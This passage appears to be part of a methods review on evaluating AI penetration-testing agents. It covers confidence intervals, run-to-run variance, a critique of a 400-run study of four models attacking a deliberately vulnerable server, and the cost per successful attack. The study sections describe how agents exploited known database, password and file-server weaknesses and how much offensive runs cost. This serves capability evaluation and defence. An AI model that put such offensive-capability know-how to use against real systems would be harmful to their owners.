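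The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives an interval of zero width when an agent succeeds every time or never. After ten failures in ten runs, the interval is 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that the agent can't do the task. The Wilson interval is 0% to 28%, which is an important difference when the capability is dangerous.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

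The Wilson interval works for repeated runs of one task. Evaluators sometimes apply a similar formula to a whole benchmark, treating 20 tasks with 20 runs each as 400 independent results. This is a mistake if they want to know how the agent would do on other similar tasks, because rerunning a task provides no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average success rate into two parts:

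variance = τ²/M + v/(N × M)

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task. τ² measures how much the true success probability p differs between tasks, and v, the average of p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable single runs are. More runs per task reduce only the v term, while more tasks reduce both terms.

One simulation ran 20 tasks 20 times each, with the tasks' success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Its standard error was 7.3 points by the correct method, but 2.5 points when the 400 runs were treated as 400 separate tasks. The expected standard error for tasks spread like this is 6.8 points. Five times as many runs would lower it only to 6.5 points, while twice as many tasks would lower it to 4.8.

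If the evaluator only wants to know how the agent does on these particular tasks, the first part of the formula drops out, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as the evaluator likes. This is often the right approach for comparing two agents on the same benchmark, but it can't show that the better agent would also do better on a client's network. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which is rarely true of security benchmarks because their designers choose tasks for their difficulty or convenience.

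### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues work out how many runs it takes to tell two agents apart on a fixed benchmark. Let s be the standard deviation of the whole-benchmark score from one round to the next, and d the true difference between the agents. If each agent does n rounds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, d must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging gives:

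n ≈ 15.7 s² / d²

With s = 1.5 points, the median in their coding experiment, this gives the nine rounds mentioned earlier for a 2-point difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds, so a 1-point difference requires 36. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of detecting the 2-point difference needs 15 rounds.

The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their twelve configurations, and eleven passed, though ten rounds can reveal only large departures. The formula also assumes that the evaluator already knows s. When the result is only one or two rounds, it's safer to run more, because one round gives no estimate of s.

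Small benchmarks need more rounds because their scores vary more. The table assumes, as before, that individual tasks are as unpredictable as those in the coding experiment.

| Tasks | s | Rounds to detect 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 71 | 4.0 | 63 | 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 221 | 36 | 9 |

The total number of runs needed hardly depends on the number of tasks. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,500 runs per agent, whether the evaluator repeats 500 tasks 9 times or 71 tasks 63 times. Security evaluators are at a disadvantage mainly because they often can't afford that many runs and their tasks tend to be long.

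Cyber ranges are the extreme case. If an agent completes a single range about half the time, s is 50 points. With the ten runs per model that UK AISI used, an evaluator could reliably tell two models apart only if their completion rates differed by about 50 or 60 points. Counting the steps completed in each run should help.

### How often a recorded pass holds up

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of a benchmark's recorded passes can be trusted. The researchers reran the grading code on the saved output, traced the answer to check whether the agent had computed it, compared the agent's final claim with the result, and repeated the task five times. They mainly used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. They counted a result as stable if all the repeats fell in the same band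 (pass, partial credit or fail).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five repeats on 87 of the tasks. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. A single passing run would not have shown whether the model could pass that task consistently. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same task for the other 22%. Scores on the typical task hardly varied between runs, but a minority of tasks were unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

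Across five models, the share of tasks that changed band when repeated ranged from 18% to 46%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, it ranged from 27% to 42% for a partly different group of models. Of the 180 passes recorded on Terminal-Bench, 68 came from tasks that did not pass every time. For Claude Fable 5.1, 21 of 43 recorded passes came from such tasks. Neither benchmark is about security, but Terminal-Bench agents work through a shell much as security agents do.

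Repeats of a recorded pass tended to score lower than the original, as expected, because a perfect score can only stay the same or get worse. Repeats of recorded failures tended to score higher for the same reason. The two effects cancelled out across all tasks, so the benchmark averages were about right even though many individual results were not.

Of the 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, 19 satisfied all four checks (23%, with a Wilson interval of 15% to 33%). The uncertainty is probably larger than this interval, since the 84 passes come from five models attempting the same 50 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 satisfied all four, and instability was the most common reason for failing.

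One of the 19 stable results shows a weakness in the stability check, which compares the repeats only with each other. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a recorded pass on a task, then scored zero in all five repeats, and the result still counted as stable. Sediqin and colleagues report this case and calculate that requiring the repeats to match the original result would lower the total to 18.

### Whether runs are independent

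Nearly all the formulas above assume that runs are independent and have the same probability of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models agents' trajectories statistically, explicitly states this assumption for pass@k and pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu also make it and leave dependent runs to future work.

Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time on days when the provider's servers are quiet and 20% of the time on days when they are busy, and half of all days are busy. Its overall success rate is 50%. If runs were independent, pass@3 would be 88% and pass^3 would be 13%. But for three runs on the same day, the true figures are 74% and 26%. Runs on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, so retrying helps less than it would if runs were independent, and all three runs succeed more often. Ten runs on one day would provide about as much information about the agent's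 overall success rate as two or three independent runs.

Several runs sometimes fail for the same reason. In a trial run of Khanal and colleagues' experiment, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%.

Khanal and colleagues also tested whether errors at different steps of the same run are independent. They found that success rates fell faster on long tasks than independent errors would explain, probably because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They say this shows that the independence assumption fails, but the result has no bearing on whether one run affects the next.

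A better test compares the spread of whole-benchmark scores with the spread that independent runs would produce. For an average score p on M tasks, the standard deviation of independent runs can't exceed √(p(1 − p)/M), apart from chance. If a busy server lowered scores across entire rounds, they would vary more than that. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues pass this test in all twelve configurations. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points against a limit of 2.1. Large shared swings are therefore unlikely in that experiment. Smaller ones could have gone unnoticed, because the limit assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which makes it too high.

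This test can't detect a condition that stays the same throughout an experiment and changes afterwards. Detecting that requires repeating the whole experiment, as Sediqin and colleagues did. After testing Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks, they retested 50 of them with the same configuration and five new runs per task. The first campaign had found 22 unstable tasks among the 87. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 would be unstable, but they found 23.

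In both campaigns, 5 of the 15 tasks with a recorded pass were unstable. The results differed on the other 35 tasks, where 18 were unstable and about 8 were expected to be. Chance may explain some of the difference, because five runs per task are a rough test. A task that an agent passes 90% of the time will look unstable in about 41% of campaigns. But the two campaigns' 95% intervals for the share of unstable tasks, 17–35% and 33–60%, barely overlap. It seems more likely that something changed between campaigns, such as the model served under the same name or the load on the servers. Sediqin and colleagues report both results and don't identify a cause.

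The best protection against day-to-day variation is to spread the runs over several days and alternate between the agents, so that problems on any one day affect all the agents equally. If all of one agent's attempts run on Monday and all of the other's on Tuesday, the evaluator can't distinguish a difference between the agents from a difference between the days. Recording each run's start time also lets the evaluator compare success rates from day to day before combining them.

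## What 400 runs against one test server showed

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models against a deliberately vulnerable server, each in a separate block of 100 runs. An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of the Claude runs. The study is still useful because few security experiments include this many runs, and a survey Erdem cites found that studies typically report 1 to 10 per model.

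Erdem also writes that earlier studies had not repeated the same model under identical conditions, which isn't quite right. *AutoPenBench* (2024), a set of penetration-testing tasks, includes a test in which an agent built on GPT-4o attempted each task ten times. It succeeded every time on a simple task and in 40% of runs on a harder one. Erdem's narrower claim to be the first to run each model 100 times against a server with several services may well be true.

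### The server and the results

The server ran three services, each with a known weakness: an online shop with a flaw in its database queries, a remote-login service with a weak password, and a file server that held confidential files and was open to anyone. Software checked which services each run had exploited. A run counted as a full success only if it exploited all three.

The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small coding model that Erdem hosted locally. All four received the same prompt, which listed the tools to use and the order of the phases. The harness allowed 25 steps per run and 300 seconds per command. Erdem collected all 400 runs within 60 hours in late March 2026.

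| Model | No service | One | Two | All three | 95% interval for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 | 77–91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 | 51–70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 | 46–65% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 | 18–34% |

These are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts. Gemini is clearly ahead and qwen clearly behind, while Claude and GPT-4o-mini are too close to tell apart.

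A single run of each model would not have ranked them reliably. At these success rates, one run each of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini would tie 54% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini would come out ahead 8% of the time. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model and target. Thirty runs would give about a 70% chance of detecting the large gap between these two models.

The ranking also depends on how much of the server an agent has to exploit. GPT-4o-mini exploited at least one service in all 100 of its runs, compared with 92 for Gemini, 79 for qwen and 69 for Claude. A defender who can't tolerate any break-in would rank GPT-4o-mini as the most dangerous of the four, although it came third on full successes. It also exploited more services per run than Claude (2.50 against 1.93). Claude's average is misleading because Claude exploited exactly two services in only 2 of its 100 runs.

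A stricter check on the file server would have changed the order again. The software counted the file server as exploited if the agent listed a confidential file, even if the agent never opened it.

| Runs in which the agent | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the confidential file | 85 | 61 | 98 | 79 |
| Downloaded files | 32 | 60 | 70 | 77 |
| Read the passwords inside | 2 | 26 | 52 | 60 |

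If a full success had required a download, Gemini would have had at most 32, while Claude would still have had about 60. If it had required reading the passwords, Gemini would have had at most 2. Gemini's 85% accurately measures how often it met Erdem's criterion, but that criterion is lenient toward an agent that looks at a file list without downloading anything.

### Four ways to fail

Erdem sorted the runs by how they ended. The table merges two categories of outage.

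| How the run ended | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |
| Provider outage | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared itself finished too early | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Stopped within three steps | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reached the step limit without full success | 7 | 0 | 23 | 3 |

qwen's main problem was stopping too soon. In 51 of the 52 runs where it declared itself finished too early, it had already exploited one or two services, most often the file server, and never got to the rest. It used about 12 of its 25 steps on average, so a higher limit would hardly have helped.

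GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, often kept exploring after it had succeeded. It reached the step limit in 72 runs, and in 49 of those it had already exploited all three services. It exploited all three and then reported that it was finished in only 7 runs. A harness that stopped each run once the third service was exploited would have saved time and tokens in most of the successful runs without changing the success rate.

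The other 23 runs that reached the limit are censored. If all of them would have succeeded with more steps, GPT-4o-mini's total would have been 79. Gemini also had 7 censored runs, which could have raised its total to 92. Without a step limit, Gemini's lead of 29 points could have been from 6 to 36. Erdem acknowledges that the limit may have lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate.

Gemini stopped early in 8 runs because the server didn't answer the usual check for whether a machine is switched on, and Gemini took it to be off. Whenever it got past this check, Gemini exploited at least two services. Erdem attributes its success to always trying a new command after one failed. This can't be the main reason, since GPT-4o-mini did the same 97% of the time and qwen 92%.

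These failures need different remedies, which a success rate alone can't show. Deng, Liu and colleagues found a similar division in 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing systems (*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, 2026). They traced 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or lost information. When they gave one system better documentation for its tools, its completion rate on a set of web tasks rose from 27% to 38%. Better documentation would probably do little for an agent that stops after the first service.

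### Claude's 39 interrupted runs

All of Claude's failures involved the outage. Erdem's failure table lists 61 successes, 32 runs dominated by provider errors, 7 runs with fewer such errors, and none in any other category. Of 1,135 requests to Anthropic, 91 (8%) returned error 529, which means the service is temporarily overloaded, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. The harness did not retry after this error. The 32 worst-affected runs averaged about three steps, and 31 of them exploited nothing.

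Claude succeeded in 61 of 100 runs if outages count as failures, and in all 61 remaining runs (interval 94–100%) if outages are excluded.

The first figure is how often the model, provider and harness together succeeded that night. It suits a firm that relies on the agent for a nightly security test, because an interrupted test leaves the server unchecked whatever the cause. The second figure is how often Claude could exploit this server when its provider was working. Someone assessing how dangerous the model is should use that one, since an attacker can wait for an outage to end.

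The 61 out of 61 comes from a rule that excludes runs with outage errors only if they failed. Outage errors occurred in 42 runs, so the rule drops the 39 that failed and keeps the 3 that succeeded. If Claude had also made a fatal mistake of its own in one of the 39, the 61 out of 61 would not reflect it. A fairer rule drops all 42, which leaves 58 successes in 58 runs. The difference is negligible here, but on a harder task the first rule could make an agent look much better than it is. Even the fairer rule is biased, because longer runs make more requests and are more likely to meet an outage. If an agent takes longer when it struggles, this rule removes some of its worst runs.

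Neither figure measures how well Claude would have done in a harness that handled outages better. Anthropic's client software retries such errors twice by default. But the errors came in clusters, and after one request failed, the next also failed 88% of the time. At that rate, two quick retries would have recovered fewer than a quarter of the failed requests. The harness would probably have had to wait much longer between retries to save most of the runs.

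The outage also made the result depend on when the evaluator stopped. Claude exploited the online shop in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50 (p = 0.002), so an evaluator who stopped after 50 runs would have reported a considerably higher success rate. The other three models showed no significant trend.

The cause of the outage is uncertain. Erdem mainly blames a surge in demand after a leak about an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes an incident on those dates to a networking fault. The company opened that incident about three hours after the Claude runs began, but its report names Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, not the Sonnet 4 that Erdem used. The outage and the incident may be the same problem, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

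### How outages became refusals

An earlier draft of the paper reported that Claude refused the task at random in 42% of runs, but there were no such refusals. The harness labeled both model refusals and most error responses from Anthropic "REFUSED", and all runs with that label were counted as refusals.

Erdem found the mistake by going back to the full logs. All 91 entries contained the same overload message. The errors came back in about half a second, while real responses took 2.2 to 5.0 seconds, so the requests probably never reached the model. In one run, Claude worked normally for four steps before the fifth request failed. A keyword search of Claude's logs for refusals found none.

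The draft had reported a server fault as a finding about AI safety. UK AISI's transcript study had the reverse problem, since its scoring hid real refusals. In both cases the success rate was calculated correctly, and the problem was visible only in the logs. Erdem now recommends logging provider errors separately from the model's behavior.

The harness also handled provider failures inconsistently. It kept runs that ended because of the overload errors, but when no step in a run produced a recognisable phase, it treated this as a total provider failure, deleted the run and repeated it. The 400 runs may therefore not include every run that started.

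### Stable outcomes, varied methods

The models labelled each step with its phase of the attack, such as scanning or attacking the shop. Erdem counted two runs as using the same strategy if their full sequences of phases matched. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in 100 runs, qwen 69 and Gemini 48.

An agent can therefore get the same result repeatedly without repeating its method. GPT-4o-mini listed the confidential file in 98 of 100 runs, but hardly ever followed the same sequence twice. Its 56 full successes followed 56 different sequences. Rabanser and colleagues point out that varying action sequences make an agent harder to audit. Varying sequences also make the agent harder to detect if a defender looks for a known sequence of events. Variety can help a firm test its own systems, because repeated runs explore more routes. Erdem suggests Gemini for confirming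 known weaknesses and GPT-4o-mini for finding as many routes as possible.

The count of strategies probably exaggerates the differences, because one extra scanning step makes a run count as a new strategy. Longer runs have more chances to differ, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps to Gemini's 16. Erdem's other measure, the entropy of the commands, is less sensitive to their order. GPT-4o-mini's commands were as varied as a random choice among about 60 equally common ones, compared with about 24 for Gemini. Entropy gives the same ranking, with a smaller gap between qwen and Gemini, but longer runs may raise it too.

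Claude's count of 28 strategies is hard to interpret. Erdem calls it an upper bound because Claude ran at a higher temperature than the other models, which tends to increase variety. But the outage lowered the count, since nearly all of the 32 worst-affected runs had the same short sequence. The other 68 runs must have produced roughly 27 strategies, or about 40 per 100 runs.

The runs also diverged later than in some other experiments. Claude's successful runs used almost identical commands for the first nine steps and diverged widely around step 13, after the main attacks. GPT-4o-mini's runs began to diverge at step 4. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 60% of the divergence began in the first two steps. Erdem's prompt probably explains much of the difference, because it laid out the order of the attack. Claude repeated itself for nine steps even at temperature 1.0, which suggests that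 detailed instructions can matter more for repeatability than the temperature setting.

### Where the time went

Most of the elapsed time went on running tools, not on waiting for the model.

| Model | Model's share of elapsed time (median run) | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4.5% | 7.4 min |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.3% | 12.5 min |
| Claude | 18.1% | 4.2 min |
| qwen | 31.1% | 3.3 min |

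Each average is the duration of the batch divided by 100, so it includes short pauses between runs. Claude's average is low partly because the outage ended many runs early.

The biggest cause of delay was trying to copy the shop's whole database, which often hit the 300-second limit. Gemini itself accounts for about 20 seconds of a typical run, so doubling its speed would save about 10 seconds, while avoiding one such timeout would save 5 minutes. Erdem rightly warns that differences in elapsed time between these models mostly reflect the commands they ran.

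The early part of a run varied much less between runs than the whole did. Claude and Gemini exploited their first service at step 4 in nearly every run that exploited anything, and qwen and GPT-4o-mini did so at about step 6. Erdem puts the first exploit at roughly 15 to 30 seconds after the start. These averages exclude runs that never exploited a service, so they describe only how quickly the successful runs got there.

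Erdem did not measure cost but guessed that it was comparable to the $0.30 to $0.60 per run reported for RapidPen, a different system.

### How far the comparison holds

The comparison between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini is the best controlled, because they ran on the same server, one after the other, with the same temperature and amount of conversation history. The 29-point difference in full successes has a 95% interval of about 17 to 41 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the step limit could account for much of it.

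Comparisons with Claude are weaker. Erdem meant to run every model at temperature 0.3, but the harness omitted the setting from its requests to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. Erdem treats this as a problem for comparing variety but not success rates, because temperature doesn't push success rates in a consistent direction. That seems too confident, since temperature can still have a large effect, as it did for DeepSWE-preview in the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues.

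The models also received different amounts of conversation history. qwen got the full history of a run, while the three commercial models got only the opening messages and roughly the last five exchanges. This could matter a lot on longer tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute 18% of the failures they examined to forgotten information, such as passwords the agent had found earlier.

It is less clear that a longer history mattered here. qwen tried passwords from the file server on the login service in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, while Claude and Gemini never did. The paper's abstract links this to longer history, but GPT-4o-mini had the same short history as Claude and Gemini. The order of attack explains the difference better. qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually went to the file server first, while Claude and Gemini attacked the login service before they had seen any passwords to reuse.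 Erdem says the experiment can't separate the effects of the model from those of its history.

The harness also intervened in the runs. When a model repeated itself or stayed too long in certain phases, the harness prompted it to move on. It also blocked some commands and returned a corrective message. Erdem acknowledges that these interventions pushed runs towards completion, so the same models might do worse in a harness without them. The interventions also affect the strategy counts, because they caused some of the phase changes.

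Erdem set up two identically configured servers, one for Claude and qwen and the other for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, but did not rebuild them between runs. One scanning tool also kept its earlier findings, which 398 of the 400 runs could reuse. Erdem estimates that this reuse saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and did not affect the number of steps. It may also have made the shop's weakness easier to confirm, since the success check relied on that tool's report.

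A harder target could produce very different results. This server had three well-known weaknesses, and the prompt named suitable tools. In *ARIA*'s repeated tests of car infotainment systems, scenarios that needed one to three navigation steps gave the same outcome every time, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. *AutoPenBench* shows a similar contrast between its easy and hard tasks. Erdem considers testing several targets the most important follow-up.

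Erdem worked alone, and the refusal mistake shows the risk of having nobody else check the labels. The paper still contains at least one smaller error. Its limitations section says GPT-4o-mini never declared itself finished, but its results describe 28 runs in which it did. However, Erdem published all 400 logs and the analysis code, and openly withdrew the refusal finding. The counts of successes and failures agree across the paper's tables.

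All four models were well behind the best available by late 2026. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step range, a far harder test than this server, in 6 of 10 attempts. Stronger models would probably exploit all three services nearly every time, as Claude did in these runs when its provider was working, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The measurement errors are more likely to recur with current agents, because outages, step limits and lenient success checks can distort results for any model.

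Erdem plans to repeat the Claude runs with the intended temperature and better handling of outages, but can no longer do so with the same model on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Sonnet 4 as retired on June 15, 2026, and the company's newer models reject any temperature other than the default.

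## Measuring what a run and a success cost

The cost of a success depends heavily on how many runs fail, as well as on the cost of each run. Among Erdem's four models, qwen achieved full success in 25 runs out of 100 and Gemini in 85. Even if all four had cost the same per run, a full success would have cost more than three times as much with qwen as with Gemini.

### What goes into the cost of a run

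Tokens are usually the largest expense when an agent uses a commercial model. Providers charge one price for input, which the model reads, and a higher one for output, which it writes. The harness sends the whole conversation again at every step, so input soon far exceeds output. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports 437 input tokens for every output token when using an agent to build and operate the paper's own test software.

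Nearly all of that input was text the model had already processed. Providers can store their work on the start of a prompt and reuse it, which they call prompt caching. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the stored one, and it can cut the price of the reused part to about a tenth. The full cost of a run is therefore:

cost = Σ (tokens of each type × price of that type) + paid tools + machines + people's time

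Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, which here is $10 per million tokens. In an invented run of 100 model calls, the conversation is 2,000 tokens long at the first call and grows by 2,000 at each later one, and the model writes 500 tokens per call.

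| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the cache | 9.9 million | $0.20 | $1.98 |
| Written to the cache | 200,000 | $10 | $2.00 |
| Output | 50,000 | $40 | $2.00 |
| Total | | | $5.98 |

Without caching, the same 100-call run would cost $82.80. A 200-call run would cost $15.96 with caching and $325.60 without it, because total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Even with caching, input makes up two thirds of the cost of the 100-call run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that input drives the cost of coding agents when caching is on.

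In practice, caching cut the bill for one company's coding agent by 88.6% in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), while *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% across three providers. Security agents may lose some of these savings because they run slow commands. If a scan takes longer than five minutes, the stored text can expire, and the next call has to store the whole conversation again. At the end of the 100-call run, the input for that call would cost about $2.00 instead of $0.06. Storing text for an hour avoids this but costs twice the input price.

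To calculate the cost of a run, an evaluator needs the token counts for each model used and that model's prices. Anthropic's safeguards can pass cybersecurity requests from Fable 5.2 to an older model, so the log should show which model answered each call. If the harness uses a second model to summarise the conversation, the cost should include that model's tokens too.

Paid tools and machines tend to cost less than tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 per hour for hosting an agent's session. An evaluator who runs a model on their own hardware pays for the machine instead of for tokens. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* treats such runs as having no marginal cost, which is reasonable only if the hardware would otherwise stand idle and the cost of electricity is negligible.

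Human labor can cost more than everything else. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour spends two hours preparing the target in the ten-run example and 15 minutes checking each run in which the agent claims success. The agent claims success five times, including the false claim in run 9, so the expert costs $325, compared with $58 for the runs. With 100 runs at the same rates, preparation would fall to $2 per run, but checking would still cost $12.50 per run. Automatic flag checking removes most of the checking cost, which is one reason CTF results look so cheap.

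### Three different averages

In the ten-run example from the first section, successful runs cost $4 on average, while total spending was $14.50 per success. The mean cost of all runs, including failures, is $58 / 10 = $5.80. An evaluator needs this last figure to budget for an experiment.

The mean cost of a successful run is the easiest measure to misuse. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only with hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

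The $20,000 also covers several dozen other findings from the same runs, so it isn't quite the cost of that one flaw. The average is a few hundred dollars per finding, though the others were less serious. The $20,000 probably excludes the fees of the security professionals Anthropic hired to check reports by hand before sending them to the software's maintainers.

All three averages can be unstable, because the cost of a run varies a lot. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding tasks. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy, which rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often viewed and edited the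 same files repeatedly. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, usually guessing too low, so a few pilot runs are a better basis for a budget than the agent's estimate.

### Deriving the cost per success

Let p be the probability that a run succeeds, S the mean cost of a successful run and F the mean cost of a failed one. If runs are independent and the evaluator keeps going until one succeeds, the expected number of runs is 1/p. One of them is the success, so the expected number of failures is 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p. Therefore:

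cost per success = S + F × (1 − p)/p

In the example, S is $4, F is $42 / 6 = $7, and p is 0.4. There are 1.5 failures per success on average, so the cost per success is $4 + $7 × 1.5 = $14.50. Dividing the mean cost per run by the success rate gives the same answer, $5.80 / 0.4. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure this second way for language models in general.

The longer form separates spending on failed runs from spending on successful ones. If the evaluator could recognise hopeless runs and stop them at half their usual cost, F would fall to $3.50 and the cost per success to $9.25. Doubling the success rate to 80%, with F unchanged, would lower the cost per success to $5.75.

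Four successes are too few to estimate the cost per success precisely. The 95% interval for the success rate in this example is 17–69%, and the formula gives a cost per success of about $39 at the low end and $7 at the high end. This range is too narrow, because it treats the $4 and $7 averages as exact. Leaving out the run with the outage changes the estimate only from $14.50 to $14.25.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to decide how to combine tasks. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each. It always solves the first, at $1 per run, and solves the second once, at $10 per run. Pooling the runs gives $110 for 11 successes, or $10 per success. Averaging the two tasks' separate costs per success, $1 and $100, gives $50.50. The pooled figure mostly reflects the easy task, while the average becomes infinite if any task has no successes. Erol and colleagues avoid the infinity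 by assuming that a human expert does the task whenever that is cheaper. Reporting each task separately is usually clearer, at least for the hard ones.

The same model can have a very different cost per success in different harnesses. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave agents ten tasks in which they had to find an input that crashes a real program. Three of the harnesses used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

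| Harness | Successes out of 10 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench's own agent | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences would mean little, but the largest figure is 11 times the smallest. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two expensive harnesses lose useful information when they cut old messages from the conversation, so the agent has to repeat its analysis. Cutting old messages also changes the start of the prompt, which probably stops the provider from reusing stored text.

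Lu and colleagues also tested four methods meant to make agents cheaper, and found that cutting the total bill can raise the cost per success. One method, Revelio, which suggests likely flaws to the agent, cut the total bill for Cybench's agent by 47%. But successes fell from five to two, so the cost per success rose from $9.87 to $13.03. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Revelio raised the bill by 15%, because the model that made the suggestions cost more than it saved. Successes rose from eight to ten, however, so the cost per success fell from $2.68 to $2.48.

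### Irregular's case for the measure

Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, argues that evaluators should report the cost per success alongside the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a 1% success rate sounds harmless, but at $1 per run it means that a success costs about $100. Its main evidence is two of its own challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Mean cost per run | Mean cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
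|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost per success is this manageable. The argument is strongest for attackers who can try many targets, retry freely and accept frequent failure. Money may be their main obstacle, and success rates alone don't show how small that obstacle is.

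The two figures are very uncertain. Irregular's table doesn't give the number of runs, but a 4.16% success rate matches one success in 24 runs, or two in 48. If it was one in 24, the 95% interval for that rate is about 0.7–20%, and the cost per success could be from $200 to $5,400.

A budget equal to the cost per success does not guarantee a success. At a success rate of 1.7%, $224 buys about 59 runs, which have a 64% chance of including at least one success. A 95% chance would take about 175 runs and $670.

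A second study, Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, found even lower costs. Three models solved nine of ten challenges based on real security flaws. Six of these cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10. Some of the original flaws had earned the people who found them rewards of up to $27,500. This comparison favors the agents, since each run began at a website known to contain a flaw. When the agents had to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges, they solved fewer and the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Wiz Research and Irregular also acknowledge that their figures exclude the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying people to work with it.

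Irregular lists several limits of the measure. One is that prices change, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per input or output token than Fable 5.1 did. Publishing token counts with the dollar figures lets readers recalculate costs when prices change. It also helps to separate the effect of lower token prices from the effect of better models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol as if their tokens cost the same, and finds that successful runs were substantially cheaper with Astra. That comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs. Astra also solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the main test, compared with Sol's 34, so the cost per success probably fell further than the comparison shows.

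An attacker's cost per success may also differ from the evaluator's. A skilled group may have a better harness and pay less, while a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluator's harness would pay more. Test systems often lack active defenders, who could make each success more expensive or prevent it.

The measure is least useful when one failure ends the attempt, for example because it alerts the defender or closes the route. Against a single important target of this kind, the probability of succeeding on the first attempt matters much more than the cost, since an attacker with a 4.16% chance has that chance whether the budget is $40 or $40,000. The $965 would still apply to an attacker with a long list of similar targets, who would succeed against about one in 24 on average.

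### When nothing succeeds

If an agent never succeeds, dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives infinity. Erol and colleagues treat this as a sign that the task is infeasible, but a handful of failures can only set a lower bound on the cost per success.

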